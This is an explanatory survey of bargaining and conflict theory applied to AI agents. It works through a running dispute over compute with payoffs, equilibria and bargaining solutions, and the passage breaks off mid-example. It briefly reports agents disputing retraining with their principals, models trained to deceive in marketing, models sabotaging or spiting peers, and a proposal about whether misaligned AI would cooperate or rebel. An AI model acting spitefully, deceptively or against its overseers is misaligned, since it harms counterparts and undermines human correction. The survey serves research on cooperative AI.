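# Bargaining and Conflict Between Autonomous Agents Under Incomplete Information

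## What conflict between agents is and the game theory needed to analyse it

Bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies how parties with partly opposed interests divide something they all want, and why they sometimes fail to. Economists apply it to wages and sales, legal scholars to lawsuits that could have been settled, and political scientists to war. A smaller and newer literature applies it to AI agents, meaning AI systems that choose actions in a dispute, for themselves or for someone else.

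Fighting seems an odd choice for capable parties because it uses up money, hardware or lives. They could have agreed at the start on whatever division the fight leads to and kept what they lost by fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), treats this as the central puzzle about war. It sets aside two common explanations, that leaders are irrational and that the leaders who order wars leave others to bear the losses, and asks how rational parties who take those losses into account could still end up fighting. Fearon argues that it is not enough to reply that both sides thought the gamble worthwhile, because a war may look better to each side than leaving things as they are and still be worse for both than a deal they could have struck beforehand.

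The puzzle also applies to AI. More intelligent agents should avoid fights caused by error. But Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, that many bargaining failures come from the parties' incentives, so general progress in AI may not prevent them.

### What counts as conflict, and between whom

Conflict here means an outcome that is worse for every party than another outcome they could have reached. Economists call such an outcome inefficient. Hammond and colleagues use much the same definition for agents whose goals partly differ, and they count lawsuits, wars and the exhaustion of a shared natural resource as conflict.

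Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, adopt this definition for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) and acknowledge that it does not single out the worst conflicts. It covers a wasted week of haggling as well as a war. It also excludes some bad outcomes. If B threatens A and A immediately hands over everything, there is no conflict in this sense, however unfair the result, because the threat has destroyed nothing and no other division would be better for both of them.

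Conflicts also differ in who is in dispute. Two agents may clash over a resource, or they may inherit a quarrel between their principals, the people or organisations they act for. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents aligned with their principals can still come into conflict when the principals' interests diverge. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's analysis to cases where the principals are states competing to build superintelligent AI, and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. An agent can also be at odds with its own principal, for instance over whether the principal may retrain it. The same theory covers all these cases, but the remedies differ. For example, one firm can sue another for breach of contract, but an AI system cannot sue the firm that runs it. Agents may also start unendorsed conflicts, which none of their principals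 would approve of on reflection.

### The compute dispute

One example can illustrate most of the theory. Two agents, A and B, act for two firms that both claim the same 100 units of computing capacity. They can divide the units in any proportion. If they fail to agree, they fight, in court or by sabotage. The winner takes all 100 units, and each side, win or lose, uses up resources worth 10 units in the fight. Unless stated otherwise, each side wins with probability one half. Fearon's illustration is nearly the same, with 100 dollars to divide and a price of 20 dollars for going to war.

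A payoff is a number that stands for how much a party values an outcome. When the outcome is uncertain, the theory uses expected utility, which multiplies the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A's expected utility from fighting, called its fighting payoff, is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 40 units, and B's is the same. An even split gives each of them 50, so both prefer it to fighting. They also both prefer every other split in the bargaining range, which here runs from 40 to 60 units for A.

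That sum treats units and utility as the same thing, which makes the agents risk-neutral. A risk-averse agent prefers a guaranteed amount to a gamble with the same average. If A's utility were the square root of its units, a free coin toss for all 100 would give it an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. A guaranteed 25 units has the same utility, so A would take any guaranteed amount above 25 over the toss.

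### Nash equilibrium

Expected utility is enough for an agent to decide how to bet on a coin toss, but against another agent the probabilities depend on what the other will do, and the other is working through the same problem. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proposed looking for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best reply to the rest. Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, test for this by asking whether any player would want to reconsider if all the players announced their strategies at the same moment. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities.

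Suppose A and B have agreed on an even split, and each must decide whether to keep to it or make a surprise grab for the whole pool. A grab against an unprepared rival succeeds with probability 0.8. The fight still reduces both sides' payoffs, so the grabber expects 70 and the victim 10. If both grab, each has an even chance of winning. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B keeps | B grabs |
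|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 50, 50 | 10, 70 |
| **A grabs** | 70, 10 | 40, 40 |

Grabbing yields more whatever the other side does. An agent that grabs gets 70 instead of 50 if its rival keeps the deal, and 40 instead of 10 if it does not. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to grab, which leaves each with 40 when both could have had 50. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard proof that individually sensible choices can produce an inefficient outcome. The equilibrium has a mixed record of predicting behaviour. Mathematicians at the Rand Corporation ran the first experiment on such a game in January 1950, and Holt and Roth report that players in that experiment and later ones have often managed some cooperation. They still find the equilibrium informative, because cooperation that is not an equilibrium tends to be unstable.

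Other games have too many equilibria. Suppose each agent instead names a demand in advance, either 55 or 45. If one asks for 55 and the other for 45, each gets what it asked for. If both ask for 45, they split the remainder and get 50 each. If both ask for 55, they fight and get 40 each. The best reply to 55 is 45, and the best reply to 45 is 55. One equilibrium therefore favours A and another favours B. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each agent asks for 55 half the time, and they fight in one case out of four. Game theorists call this structure Chicken. Nash had noted that all equilibria are worth the same to the players in two-player games of pure opposition, but not necessarily in other games. When agents are dividing 100 units, which equilibrium they reach can matter as much as whether they reach one. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), a research agenda, uses Chicken to show how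 a credible commitment by one side can settle who gives way.

### Types and beliefs

Each agent in these games knows the other's payoffs, but this is not true of most real disputes, and for a long time that blocked progress in the theory. A's choice depends on what A believes about B's payoffs, on what A believes B believes about A's payoffs, and so on without end. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, gave the example of two firms that compete on price without knowing each other's costs or finances, or how much the rival knows about their own.

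Harsanyi avoided the infinite regress of beliefs about beliefs by imagining a lottery before play begins. The lottery assigns each player a type, which covers everything private to that player, including its costs, its strength and what it knows about the other side. Each player sees only its own type, but all of them know the odds of the draw, which game theorists call the common prior. This is like a card game in which everyone knows the deck but nobody sees another player's hand, and the ordinary methods of game theory apply to it.

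The common prior is a strong assumption because it implies that two rational agents with the same information must hold the same beliefs. If A and B disagree about who would win a fight, at least one of them must know something the other does not. Fearon relies on this inference. Harsanyi also extended the theory to players whose beliefs do not fit a single prior, which may well describe agents that different companies trained on different data.

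A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each type does best given the others' strategies and its beliefs about their types. In the compute dispute, suppose B is either strong, meaning the even match assumed above, or weak, with only a 0.3 chance of winning. B knows its own type, but A knows only that B is weak with probability 0.4. A fight is worth 60 to A and 20 to B if B is weak, and 40 to each if B is strong. A may demand 70 or 50, and a refusal means a fight. In one equilibrium, A demands 70, a weak B accepts the remaining 30, and a strong B fights. A expects 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52, which is more than the certain 50 from the lower demand. The agents therefore fight with probability 0.6, even though each is choosing its best strategy given what it knows.

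The same game has another Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which both types of B plan to refuse a demand of 70. A fight with a B of unknown type is worth 48 to A, so A asks for only 50, and B never has to act on its plan. This equilibrium looks suspicious because a weak B faced with a demand of 70 would rather take 30 than fight for 20.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the version for games played in steps, excludes empty threats of this sort. Every move must be the best one from that point on, given the mover's beliefs, and players must update those beliefs from the moves they observe, using Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The rule does not determine beliefs after a move that had zero probability in equilibrium. Suppose A can respond to a refusal by either fighting or settling for 50. If only a strong B refused, A would infer from a refusal that B was strong and would settle, since 50 beats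 40. But then a weak B would refuse as well. Beliefs and moves are consistent only when both types refuse. A then learns nothing from the refusal and still puts the chance of a weak B at 0.4. A fight is worth only 48 to A, so it settles, and the extra move has prevented the fight.

### A checklist of causes

Fearon found two explanations convincing for why rational parties go to war: they have private information that they have reason to misrepresent, or they cannot commit to a deal. He accepted that indivisible stakes could also cause war in principle, but doubted that they often do, since parties can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Clifton and colleagues extend his account into a list of four causes that an analyst can check for in any dispute.

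1. Does either side have private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and does something keep it from disclosing that information? Uncertainty turns every demand into a gamble, like A's demand of 70. Secrecy needs its own explanation, because if both sides learned exactly how willing the other was to fight, peaceful equilibria would open up.
2. Can each side commit to the settlement? In the grabbing game both agents would gladly sign a contract to keep the even split, if somebody would enforce it. A related case is the party that attacks now because its rival will soon be stronger and cannot credibly promise to hold back later.
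3. Could the two sides be aiming at different settlements? This is miscoordination. In the game of 55 and 45, asking for 55 is the better choice for any agent that thinks the other more likely than not to ask for 45. If both think so they fight, although neither has a secret about its strength.
4. Do the parties' preferences make conflict cheap? Suppose A is spiteful and counts each unit B loses as half a unit gained. The even split then beats fighting by 5 for A, where it used to beat it by 10. If A counts B's losses in full, the advantage disappears. A taste for risk, or a wish to go on punishing a rival who will not give in, works in a similar direction.

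The authors believe the list is complete "except for a few implausible edge cases", such as an agent that refuses to cooperate because it suspects its counterpart of punishing cooperators. They argue for this informally, by elimination, citing a 2010 result by Kalai and co-authors for games in which everyone knows everyone's payoffs. If players can make conditional commitments ("I will do my part if you are committed to yours") and can draw lots together, then any efficient outcome that gives each player more than it could secure alone is an equilibrium. So if a game has only inefficient equilibria, either the players cannot commit, or the prize is indivisible and they cannot draw lots for it, or they do not know each other's payoffs. If a game does have an efficient equilibrium, the players may still miss it because they settle into a worse one or guess each other's strategies wrongly. And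 if no outcome is better for everyone than fighting, the explanation lies in what the parties want.

Miscoordination is the main addition to Fearon's account, which assumes that parties find an efficient equilibrium whenever one exists. Clifton and colleagues assume only that each agent maximises its expected utility given its own beliefs. This assumption is weaker, and more believable for agents that have never met.

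The argument covers rational agents only. An agent that misreads an offer or miscalculates can start a fight for reasons not on the list. A "yes" to one of the questions also does not mean that a fight will follow. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and likened explaining a particular war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The checklist is more useful for choosing a remedy than for predicting a particular fight.

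### What may set AI agents apart

The theorems of game theory do not depend on who the players are, so they hold for AI agents too. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) points out, however, that the theory's developers mostly had humans in mind, or organisations that humans run. AI agents may have different moves open to them.

Developers can easily copy software, so an agent may bargain with something very like itself or give its counterpart a copy of itself to examine. Code also determines how an AI agent behaves. As *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) explains, others can therefore sometimes predict an agent by reading its code or running a copy in simulation, although an agent with a private source of randomness can remain partly unpredictable. The extreme case is the program game, in which each player submits a program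 that can read the other players' programs before acting. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language models playing such games both cooperated and deceived.

AI agents can also act faster than people, and Hammond and colleagues note that delegating decisions to them could increase both the speed and the scale at which conflicts emerge. Delegation brings back a problem that Fearon left out of his argument, that of leaders who gain from a war while others bear its costs. He considered such cases very important in practice. In the compute dispute, the two firms bear the costs of fighting, and how A was built and instructed determines whether it weighs those 10 units as its firm would.

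## Finding the settlements both sides prefer to fighting

To find out what two agents could agree on, an analyst needs to know what is at stake, how likely each side is to win a fight, and how much each would lose by fighting even if it won. We assume for now that A and B know all of this too, since private information causes problems of its own.

In the compute dispute, let A's chance of winning rise to 0.7 while a fight still costs each side 10 units. A's fighting payoff is now 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60 units, and B's is 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20. A will refuse less than 60 of the 100 units and B will refuse less than 20, so the bargaining range for A's share runs from 60 to 80.

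In general, if the prize is worth V, A wins with probability p, and a fight costs the two sides c_A and c_B, then A's share can lie anywhere between

pV − c_A and pV + c_B.

The width of this range is c_A + c_B, the amount the fight would destroy. Changing p shifts the range without changing its width (in the even match it ran from 40 to 60). An imbalance of power therefore does not in itself make settlement harder, but it does give the stronger side more. The cost relative to the prize is what matters, as Fearon points out. If the agents were disputing 20 units at the same cost of 10 each, B's fighting payoff would be −4, and B would rather give up the whole prize than fight.

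### Why costly fighting leaves room for a deal

Fearon proved that under fairly weak assumptions, the range always contains at least one settlement. In *Causes of War*, a survey of the economic theory, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) point to one split that always works: each side gets a share equal to its chance of winning. In the compute dispute, that means 70 units for A and 30 for B. Any agent that is not risk-seeking likes a certain 70 at least as much as a 0.7 chance of all 100. A also loses 10 units by fighting, whatever the outcome, so it strictly prefers the split. The same reasoning applies to B. Since both strictly prefer 70–30 to fighting, they also prefer splits close to it, so the range has some width. The argument works for any loss from fighting above zero.

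Fearon states three assumptions behind this result. The first is that both sides know there is one true probability that A would win. If A puts its own chance at 0.7 and B puts its chance at 0.6, A wants at least 60 units and B at least 50, and no split can satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational parties would realise they cannot both be right, so they know that some mutually acceptable split exists even if they cannot tell which.

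The second assumption is that neither side is risk-seeking. Risk aversion widens the range of settlements both sides prefer to fighting, and can create one even when fighting costs nothing. With the square-root utility from the coin-toss example, A would value a 0.7 chance of winning 100 units the same as a certain 49. A risk-neutral B would let A have up to 70 units, so they could settle anywhere between 49 and 70.

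Third, the parties must be able to divide the prize finely enough to reach a point inside the range.

### Choosing a point in the range

A and B still have to decide how to divide the 20 units between 60 and 80. In one branch of bargaining theory, researchers list properties, called axioms, that a reasonable division should have, and then work out which rule satisfies them. The rule's inputs are the payoffs the parties could reach by agreement and the disagreement point, which is what they receive if bargaining fails (here, 60 for A and 20 for B).

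John Nash proposed four axioms in 1950. Efficiency means that no other feasible division is better for both parties. Symmetry means that parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. Scale invariance means that the division does not depend on the units used to measure utility. Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that removing options the parties would not have chosen should not change what they choose. Nash proved that the only rule satisfying all four axioms is to pick the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

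Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to Nash's last axiom in 1975 because, under Nash's rule, new options that favour one party can leave that party worse off. They replaced the axiom with a requirement that this never happen. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Kalai later described a third rule, the egalitarian solution, which gives both parties equal gains but is not scale invariant.

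If A and B both value units one for one, all three rules give A 70 units. When A gains g units above 60, B gains 20 − g. The product of the gains is largest at g = 10, each side's largest possible gain is 20, and the gains are equal at 10.

The rules can lead to different settlements when the parties value units differently. Suppose B values units above its fighting payoff at the square root of their number, so the first few are worth much more to it than later ones.

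| Solution | Condition on A's gain g | A's units | B's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | maximise g × √(20 − g) | 73.3 | 26.7 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | g/20 = √(20 − g)/√20 | 72.4 | 27.6 |
| Egalitarian | g = √(20 − g) | 64 | 36 |

Nash's rule gives B less because B's last few units are worth little to it, so the product of the two sides' gains rises when those units go to A. The egalitarian rule gives B more because B needs 16 extra units to gain as much utility as A gains from 4. That result depends heavily on the scale of the utilities. Doubling all of B's utilities would change none of B's choices, yet it would raise A's egalitarian share from 64 to 67.2 without changing the shares under the other two rules. Anyone who uses the egalitarian rule therefore has to defend a claim about how a unit's worth to A compares with its worth to B. Such a claim would be hard to defend for two AI agents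 whose developers chose the scales of their reward functions more or less arbitrarily.

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions respond differently if a regulation caps A's share at 74. The Nash solution stays at 73.3, because the cap removes only options that the rule did not select. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution drops to 69.9, because A's best possible gain has fallen from 20 to 14. Both results are defensible. Experiments on people have not consistently supported any of the three rules, and agents that consider different rules fair may fight over the disagreement.

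### Bargaining by turns

The axioms don't specify how the parties haggle. In 1982, Ariel Rubinstein supplied a procedure in which one party proposes a split, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-proposal in the next round. Each round of delay multiplies the value of any agreement by a factor d, slightly below one.

Let x be the fraction of the prize that a proposer gets in equilibrium. A party that refuses an offer becomes the proposer in the next round and gets x then, which is worth dx now. So the current proposer has to offer dx and keeps the rest:

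x = 1 − dx, which gives x = 1/(1 + d).

The responder gets d/(1 + d). If each round of delay reduces the value by a tenth (d = 0.9), the first proposer gets 52.6 units out of 100 and the responder gets 47.4. They agree at once, but the threat of delay determines the split.

This is the only equilibrium in which both parties behave sensibly after every possible refusal. Suppose there were several such equilibria, and let M and m be the most and the least that a proposer could get in any of them. A responder never accepts less than dm, so M is at most 1 − dm. It never refuses more than dM, so m is at least 1 − dM. These two bounds imply that M and m both equal 1/(1 + d).

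As rounds get shorter, d approaches one and the split approaches 50–50, which is what Nash's solution gives when disagreement leaves both with nothing. If two programs exchange offers in milliseconds, going first would give a program almost no advantage. But patience still matters. If the prize loses 2 per cent of its value to A each round and 4 per cent of its value to B, A gets about two thirds of it.

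### Fighting as a disagreement point or an outside option

Fearon describes war as an outside option, while Baliga and Sjöström treat it as the disagreement outcome. The bargaining range is the same either way, but in the compute dispute the choice between the two treatments changes A's payoff by about 10 units.

Suppose first that talks can collapse without either agent choosing to fight. After every refusal, there is a small chance that an operator loses patience and orders an attack. Each side must then weigh its fighting payoff when considering each offer, and alternating offers lead to Nash's solution with fighting as the disagreement point, which gives A about 70.

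Now suppose that refusing an offer only causes delay, and that a fight starts only if one side deliberately walks away from the talks. Two patient agents with no possibility of fighting would split the pool evenly. Because A can get 60 by fighting, B has to offer it about 60 instead of 50. A may threaten to fight if offered less than 70, but B can ignore the threat, because an agent offered 61 units has no reason to start a fight worth 60. If A's fighting payoff were below 50, the option to fight would not help it.

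An analyst should therefore ask what happens while the agents are still bargaining. The answer would not have mattered in the even match, because both readings give each side 50.

The procedure can matter even more. Baliga and Sjöström note that if one side can make a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, the other gets only the smallest share it would accept instead of war. A would get 80 units as the proposer and 60 as the responder.

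### Making the fight worse

When fighting is the disagreement point, a party can improve its deal by making the fight worse for the other side, even if this also makes the fight somewhat worse for itself. Suppose A can prepare sabotage that would raise B's cost of fighting from 10 units to 20 and its own from 10 to 15. The fighting payoffs fall to 55 for A and 10 for B, the range becomes 55 to 90, and its midpoint moves from 70 to 72.5. A gains 2.5 units even though its own fallback is worse. With risk-neutral parties the midpoint is pV + (c_B − c_A)/2, so a threat improves a party's deal whenever it would raise the other side's cost of fighting by more than its own.

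Nash studied this as a game with variable threats, in which both parties choose threats and then bargain. If B prepares the same kind of sabotage, each side's loss from fighting rises to 25 and the midpoint returns to 70. Neither side gains anything, but a fight would now destroy 50 units instead of 20.

If fighting is an outside option, the same preparation backfires on A. A's fighting payoff drops to 55, so a patient B will offer A roughly that much.

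A wider range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting also does not guarantee peace. Baliga and Sjöström analyse a model in which each side can try to seize part of the prize and make its own retreat impossible. In this model, a higher cost of war makes war more likely, because the victim of a seizure will concede more to avoid fighting, which makes both sides more tempted to attempt one.

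### Preferences that narrow the range

All of this assumes that each agent cares only about its own units and does not seek risk. Clifton and colleagues call preferences conflict-prone if they make fighting less bad for the agent that holds them.

The effect of spite is the simplest to calculate. If A again counts each unit B loses as half a unit gained, a fight that leaves B with 20 is worth 60 − 0.5 × 20 = 50 to A. A settlement that gives A a share of x is worth x − 0.5 × (100 − x), which equals 50 when x is 66.7. This is A's new minimum, up from 60. If B is equally spiteful, the most it will concede falls from 80 to 73.3, and the range shrinks to a third of its width. If both count the other's losses in full, only the 70–30 split is left, and both are indifferent between that and fighting.

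When only A is spiteful, the range is narrower, but its midpoint rises from 70 to 73.3. Mild spite can therefore earn the spiteful agent more units, as long as the other side knows about it and the two still settle.

If the agents are risk-seeking, there may be no settlement that both prefer to fighting. Suppose each agent's utility is its units squared and divided by 100, and fighting still costs each agent 10 on that scale. A fight is worth 60 to A and 20 to B as before, but A now needs 77.5 units to get a utility of 60, and B needs 44.7 to get a utility of 20. Together they need 122 units, and there are only 100 to divide. Fearon doubted that many state leaders have such preferences, since they would have to act like compulsive gamblers staking their own regimes. AI systems may vary more in their attitudes to risk. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language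 Models* (2026), language models played a six-player game against copies of themselves, in 30 sessions of 100 hands each. Some models consistently avoided uncertain hands and others readily entered and escalated, although all won about equally often. Bold play may reflect strategy rather than a taste for risk, so this is only weak evidence about what the models would do in a dispute.

*Risk-Averse AIs*, a proposal from the research organisation Forethought, would push in the opposite direction by having companies train AI systems to be risk-averse about resources. A strongly risk-averse system gets most of the satisfaction it can from a modest payment, so it cares mainly about the chance of being paid at all. Forethought argues that a system with bad goals would then cooperate roughly when it thinks it is more likely to be paid for cooperating than to succeed in a rebellion. A system powerful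 enough to be nearly certain of winning would not meet this condition.

An unforgiving agent would rather keep punishing its rival than accept less than its preferred settlement. If A insists on at least 75 units and B on at least 30, they will fight as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to make one. Clifton and colleagues consider the extreme cases, where an agent loses nothing by fighting, quite unlikely. They are more concerned about milder versions, which narrow the range of settlements both sides prefer to fighting and so leave less room for error when the agents are also uncertain about each other.

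### Prizes that nobody can divide

A wide range can also contain no feasible settlement. If the two sides were bargaining over sole control of what the whole pool runs instead of the 100 units, and control were worth 100 to whichever side had it, any settlement would leave one side with nothing. Fighting is worth 60 to A and 20 to B, so neither would accept that.

A and B could use the remedies Fearon had in mind. A could take control and pay B between 20 and 40 units, the two could alternate control, or they could draw lots with a 0.7 chance for A, which gives A an expected value of 70 and B 30. Princes once bought and sold territory, the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to allocate building contracts. When parties do not use these devices, Fearon looks for the reason in politics and convention. For example, nobody proposed settling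 the dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War by alternating two kings of Spain, an arrangement the Spanish would hardly have accepted.

Unlike an immediate side payment, a lottery works only if the loser accepts the result. If B loses the draw, it gets nothing, while a fight is still worth 20 to it, so it has a reason to fight. Baliga and Sjöström credit the political scientist Robert Powell with the point that the parties may be unable to commit to the result. They also cite work on disputes over sacred sites, in which each side accepts only complete victory. Neither payments nor lotteries help in those disputes, because the obstacle is the parties' preferences.

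### Whether training could produce spite

Some ways of training agents might reward spite, even though developers do not intend it. If a developer scores each of two agents by its own result minus its rival's, both sides count the other's losses in full. This is the extreme case calculated above, in which the range closes to a single point. An agent scored this way does better by giving up 4 units if its rival then loses 10. If the developer instead compares each agent with the average of 29 others, harming any one of them raises an agent's score much less.

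In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define spite as an intrinsic motive to frustrate others' preferences, at least under some conditions, and suggest several ways training could instil it. Training that selects the top scorer in a group could favour spite, because harming the others improves an agent's chance of coming first. Spite might also benefit an agent because rivals concede more if they believe it is willing to accept the losses from a fight, as the shift in the midpoint to 73.3 illustrates. Or a model might learn spite from human examples. Macé and colleagues note that people rarely have a general wish to harm others, but that the wish to punish wrongdoers is everywhere, and people often take revenge in ways that make little sense as deterrence. That makes vengeful AI agents easier to imagine than purely malicious ones. Hammond and colleagues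 similarly draw an analogy with human evolution, which plausibly favoured vengefulness and spite towards outsiders.

The experimental evidence covers only parts of this argument. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that an agent trained to minimise a partner's reward will sabotage a cooperative game against its own interest. This result follows almost directly from the training objective. It confirms that agents can learn spiteful behaviour when the objective explicitly rewards it.

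Other work shows that competitive or self-interested training can change a model's behaviour more widely without making it spiteful. Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans, in *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, trained a language model to maximise its own payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect and then became more selfish in unrelated tasks, such as deciding how much to give to someone else. This supports the idea that a taste learned in one game can spread. But pure selfishness is consistent with the bargaining range, which already assumes selfish agents. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tuned models to win customers, votes and attention in simulations. A 6.3 per cent rise in sales came with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. The models deceived in order to win, which does not show that they valued anyone's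 loss.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing selection on relative success. In its game, six players each hold 40 units and pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, they may lose whatever they kept. Within a group, whoever pays least ends up ahead of the rest. The researchers measured how five commercial models played together, then simulated a process in which agents copy higher earners. When the whole population was a single group of six, the process favoured the model that paid least. With a 0.9 chance of losing everything, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for models picked at random. In larger mixed populations, at moderate and high risk, the process favoured a model that paid its fair share. This fits the prediction that selection is most harmful when agents compete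 mainly against the ones they can hurt. However, the model favoured in the single group seems to have been free-riding out of habit, because it stopped paying in the last round whether or not the group needed its money. The study also did not retrain any model.

Some models make choices that look spiteful. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya et al., 2025) had eight models choose between pairs of scores for themselves and a peer. In one version the options were 5 for itself and 7 for the peer, 4 and 1, 2 and −2, or −1 and −6. Meta's Llama-4-Maverick moved towards options that lowered its own score but penalised the peer heavily, and in one transcript a Qwen model gave up four points to lower its opponent's score. But the prompts described an evaluation and told each model whether it was ahead or behind, so a model could reasonably conclude that the aim was to win. Ramamoorthy and colleagues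 also interpret one option inconsistently, as a sign of fairness when Mistral's model picks it and as disguised competitiveness when the models from Anthropic and DeepSeek do.

None of these experiments trained a language model on relative scores and then tested whether it would give up some of its own reward to harm a rival in an unrelated dispute. The claim that relative rewards lead to lasting spite is therefore plausible but supported only indirectly. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a UK charity, now has a research agenda on spitefulness and punitiveness in language models.

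Some precautions are easy enough to take without waiting for that evidence. Macé and colleagues suggest selecting agents on absolute instead of relative performance, replacing zero-sum training games where other tasks teach the same skills, and filtering vengeful examples out of human data. They acknowledge that rivals may offer worse deals to an agent they know is not spiteful. In the compute dispute, that loss is the difference between 73.3 units and 70. They expect the loss to be small in practice because rivals often won't be able to tell how spiteful an agent is.

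## Working out when private information makes bargaining fail

When A and B both know how a fight would probably end, they can tell which splits they would both prefer to fighting and only have to choose one. An agent that does not know its rival's strength or costs cannot tell which splits those are, so it may ask for too much.

### One final offer

Suppose B is either weak, so that A would win a fight with probability 0.7, or strong, so that A would win with probability 0.4. B knows its type and A does not. Fighting still costs each side 10 units.

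| | A's fighting payoff | B's fighting payoff | Shares for B that both prefer to fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B is weak** | 60 | 20 | 20 to 40 |
| **B is strong** | 30 | 50 | 50 to 70 |

A makes one final offer, and B fights if it refuses. If A offers 50 units, both types of B accept and A keeps 50. If A offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A expects only 30. No other offer is worth considering. If A offers between 20 and 50, a weak B gets more than it needs and a strong B still fights. If A offers less than 20, both types fight.

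Let s be the probability that B is strong. The low offer gives A an expected 80(1 − s) + 30s = 80 − 50s units, which is more than 50 when s is below 0.6. Below that point, A makes the low offer and fights every strong B. At s = 0.3, A expects 65 units and fights three times in ten. Each fight is wasteful because A gets 30 and B gets 50, when both would have preferred a split of 40 for A and 60 for B.

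The threshold depends on two amounts. Compared with the safe offer, the low offer gains A 30 units from a weak B and loses it 20 against a strong one. In general, if A wins with probability p_W against a weak B and p_S against a strong one, it gambles when

(1 − s)(p_W − p_S)V > s(c_A + c_B).

A is more willing to risk war when the gap between the types is larger, and less willing when fighting would bring greater losses. Fearon showed that under broad conditions the best demand carries some risk of war, provided the side making it cannot learn the other's private information and its own losses from fighting would not be too large. Powell (2006) also concludes that the best offer usually leaves some chance of rejection and war.

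The same gamble arises when A knows B's strength but not its costs. If the two are evenly matched and B's cost of fighting is either 10 or 30 units, B needs 40 or 20 units respectively to settle. Under the threshold given in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013), A gambles if the probability that B has the high cost exceeds (10 + 10)/(30 + 10), or one half. So two agents can agree exactly on each side's chance of winning and still fight. Fearon uses this point against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who held that wars usually begin when nations disagree about their relative strength.

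A has no reason to believe what B says about its own strength, because a weak B would gain 30 units by claiming to be strong.

Fey and colleagues found that, in their model, A has no reason to raise its demand after B accepts a low offer and so reveals its weakness. A weak B that accepts 20 is already taking the least it would settle for, so A has nothing more to extract.

### Why a better procedure may not help

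A single final offer is a crude way to bargain, and a cleverer procedure might avoid these failures. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that for one important class of disputes no procedure can. They considered a seller with one indivisible object and a buyer who may want it, under these conditions:

- Each side knows what the object is worth to it, and knows only a probability distribution for the other's value. The two values are independent.
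- Each distribution has positive density over a whole interval, and the two intervals overlap, so neither side can be sure beforehand that a sale is worthwhile.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, and their utility is the value of the object plus money.
- Both take part voluntarily, which means that no type of either side expects to lose by taking part.
- No outsider subsidises the deal.

The theorem is that no bargaining procedure then has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

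The proof begins with the revelation principle, which covers all bargaining procedures at once. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, a mediator could ask both sides for their values in confidence and then carry out the moves each would have made. Honest answers are an equilibrium of this mediated game, because lying to the mediator amounts to playing another type's strategy in the original game, which would not have left that side better off. It is therefore enough to study procedures in which both sides report honestly.

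Neither the buyer nor the seller can expect to gain by misreporting its value. A buyer has an incentive to understate its value to get a lower price. To remove this incentive, the buyer's expected gain must rise with its value, at a rate equal to its probability of getting the object. The seller's expected gain must fall as its value rises, at a rate equal to its probability of selling.

The last step is to add up these gains. Suppose both values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In an efficient procedure, a buyer with value v gets the object with probability v, since that is the chance that the seller's value is lower. Its expected gain must then be at least v²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. By symmetry the seller also needs 1/6 on average, so together they need 1/3. But efficient trade creates an average gain of only 1/6, and somebody would have to pay in the other 1/6. For other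 distributions the missing amount is

∫ F_seller(t) × (1 − F_buyer(t)) dt,

where F(t) is the probability that a side's value is below t, and the integral runs from the buyer's lowest possible value to the seller's highest. This amount is positive whenever the two intervals overlap.

### How much is lost

The loss from private information can be modest. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson studied a double auction in which the buyer and seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the average of the two. Otherwise the seller keeps the object.

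Let both values be spread evenly between 0 and 100. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, both sides follow linear rules:

- a seller with value v asks for 25 + 2v/3;
- a buyer with value v bids 8.3 + 2v/3.

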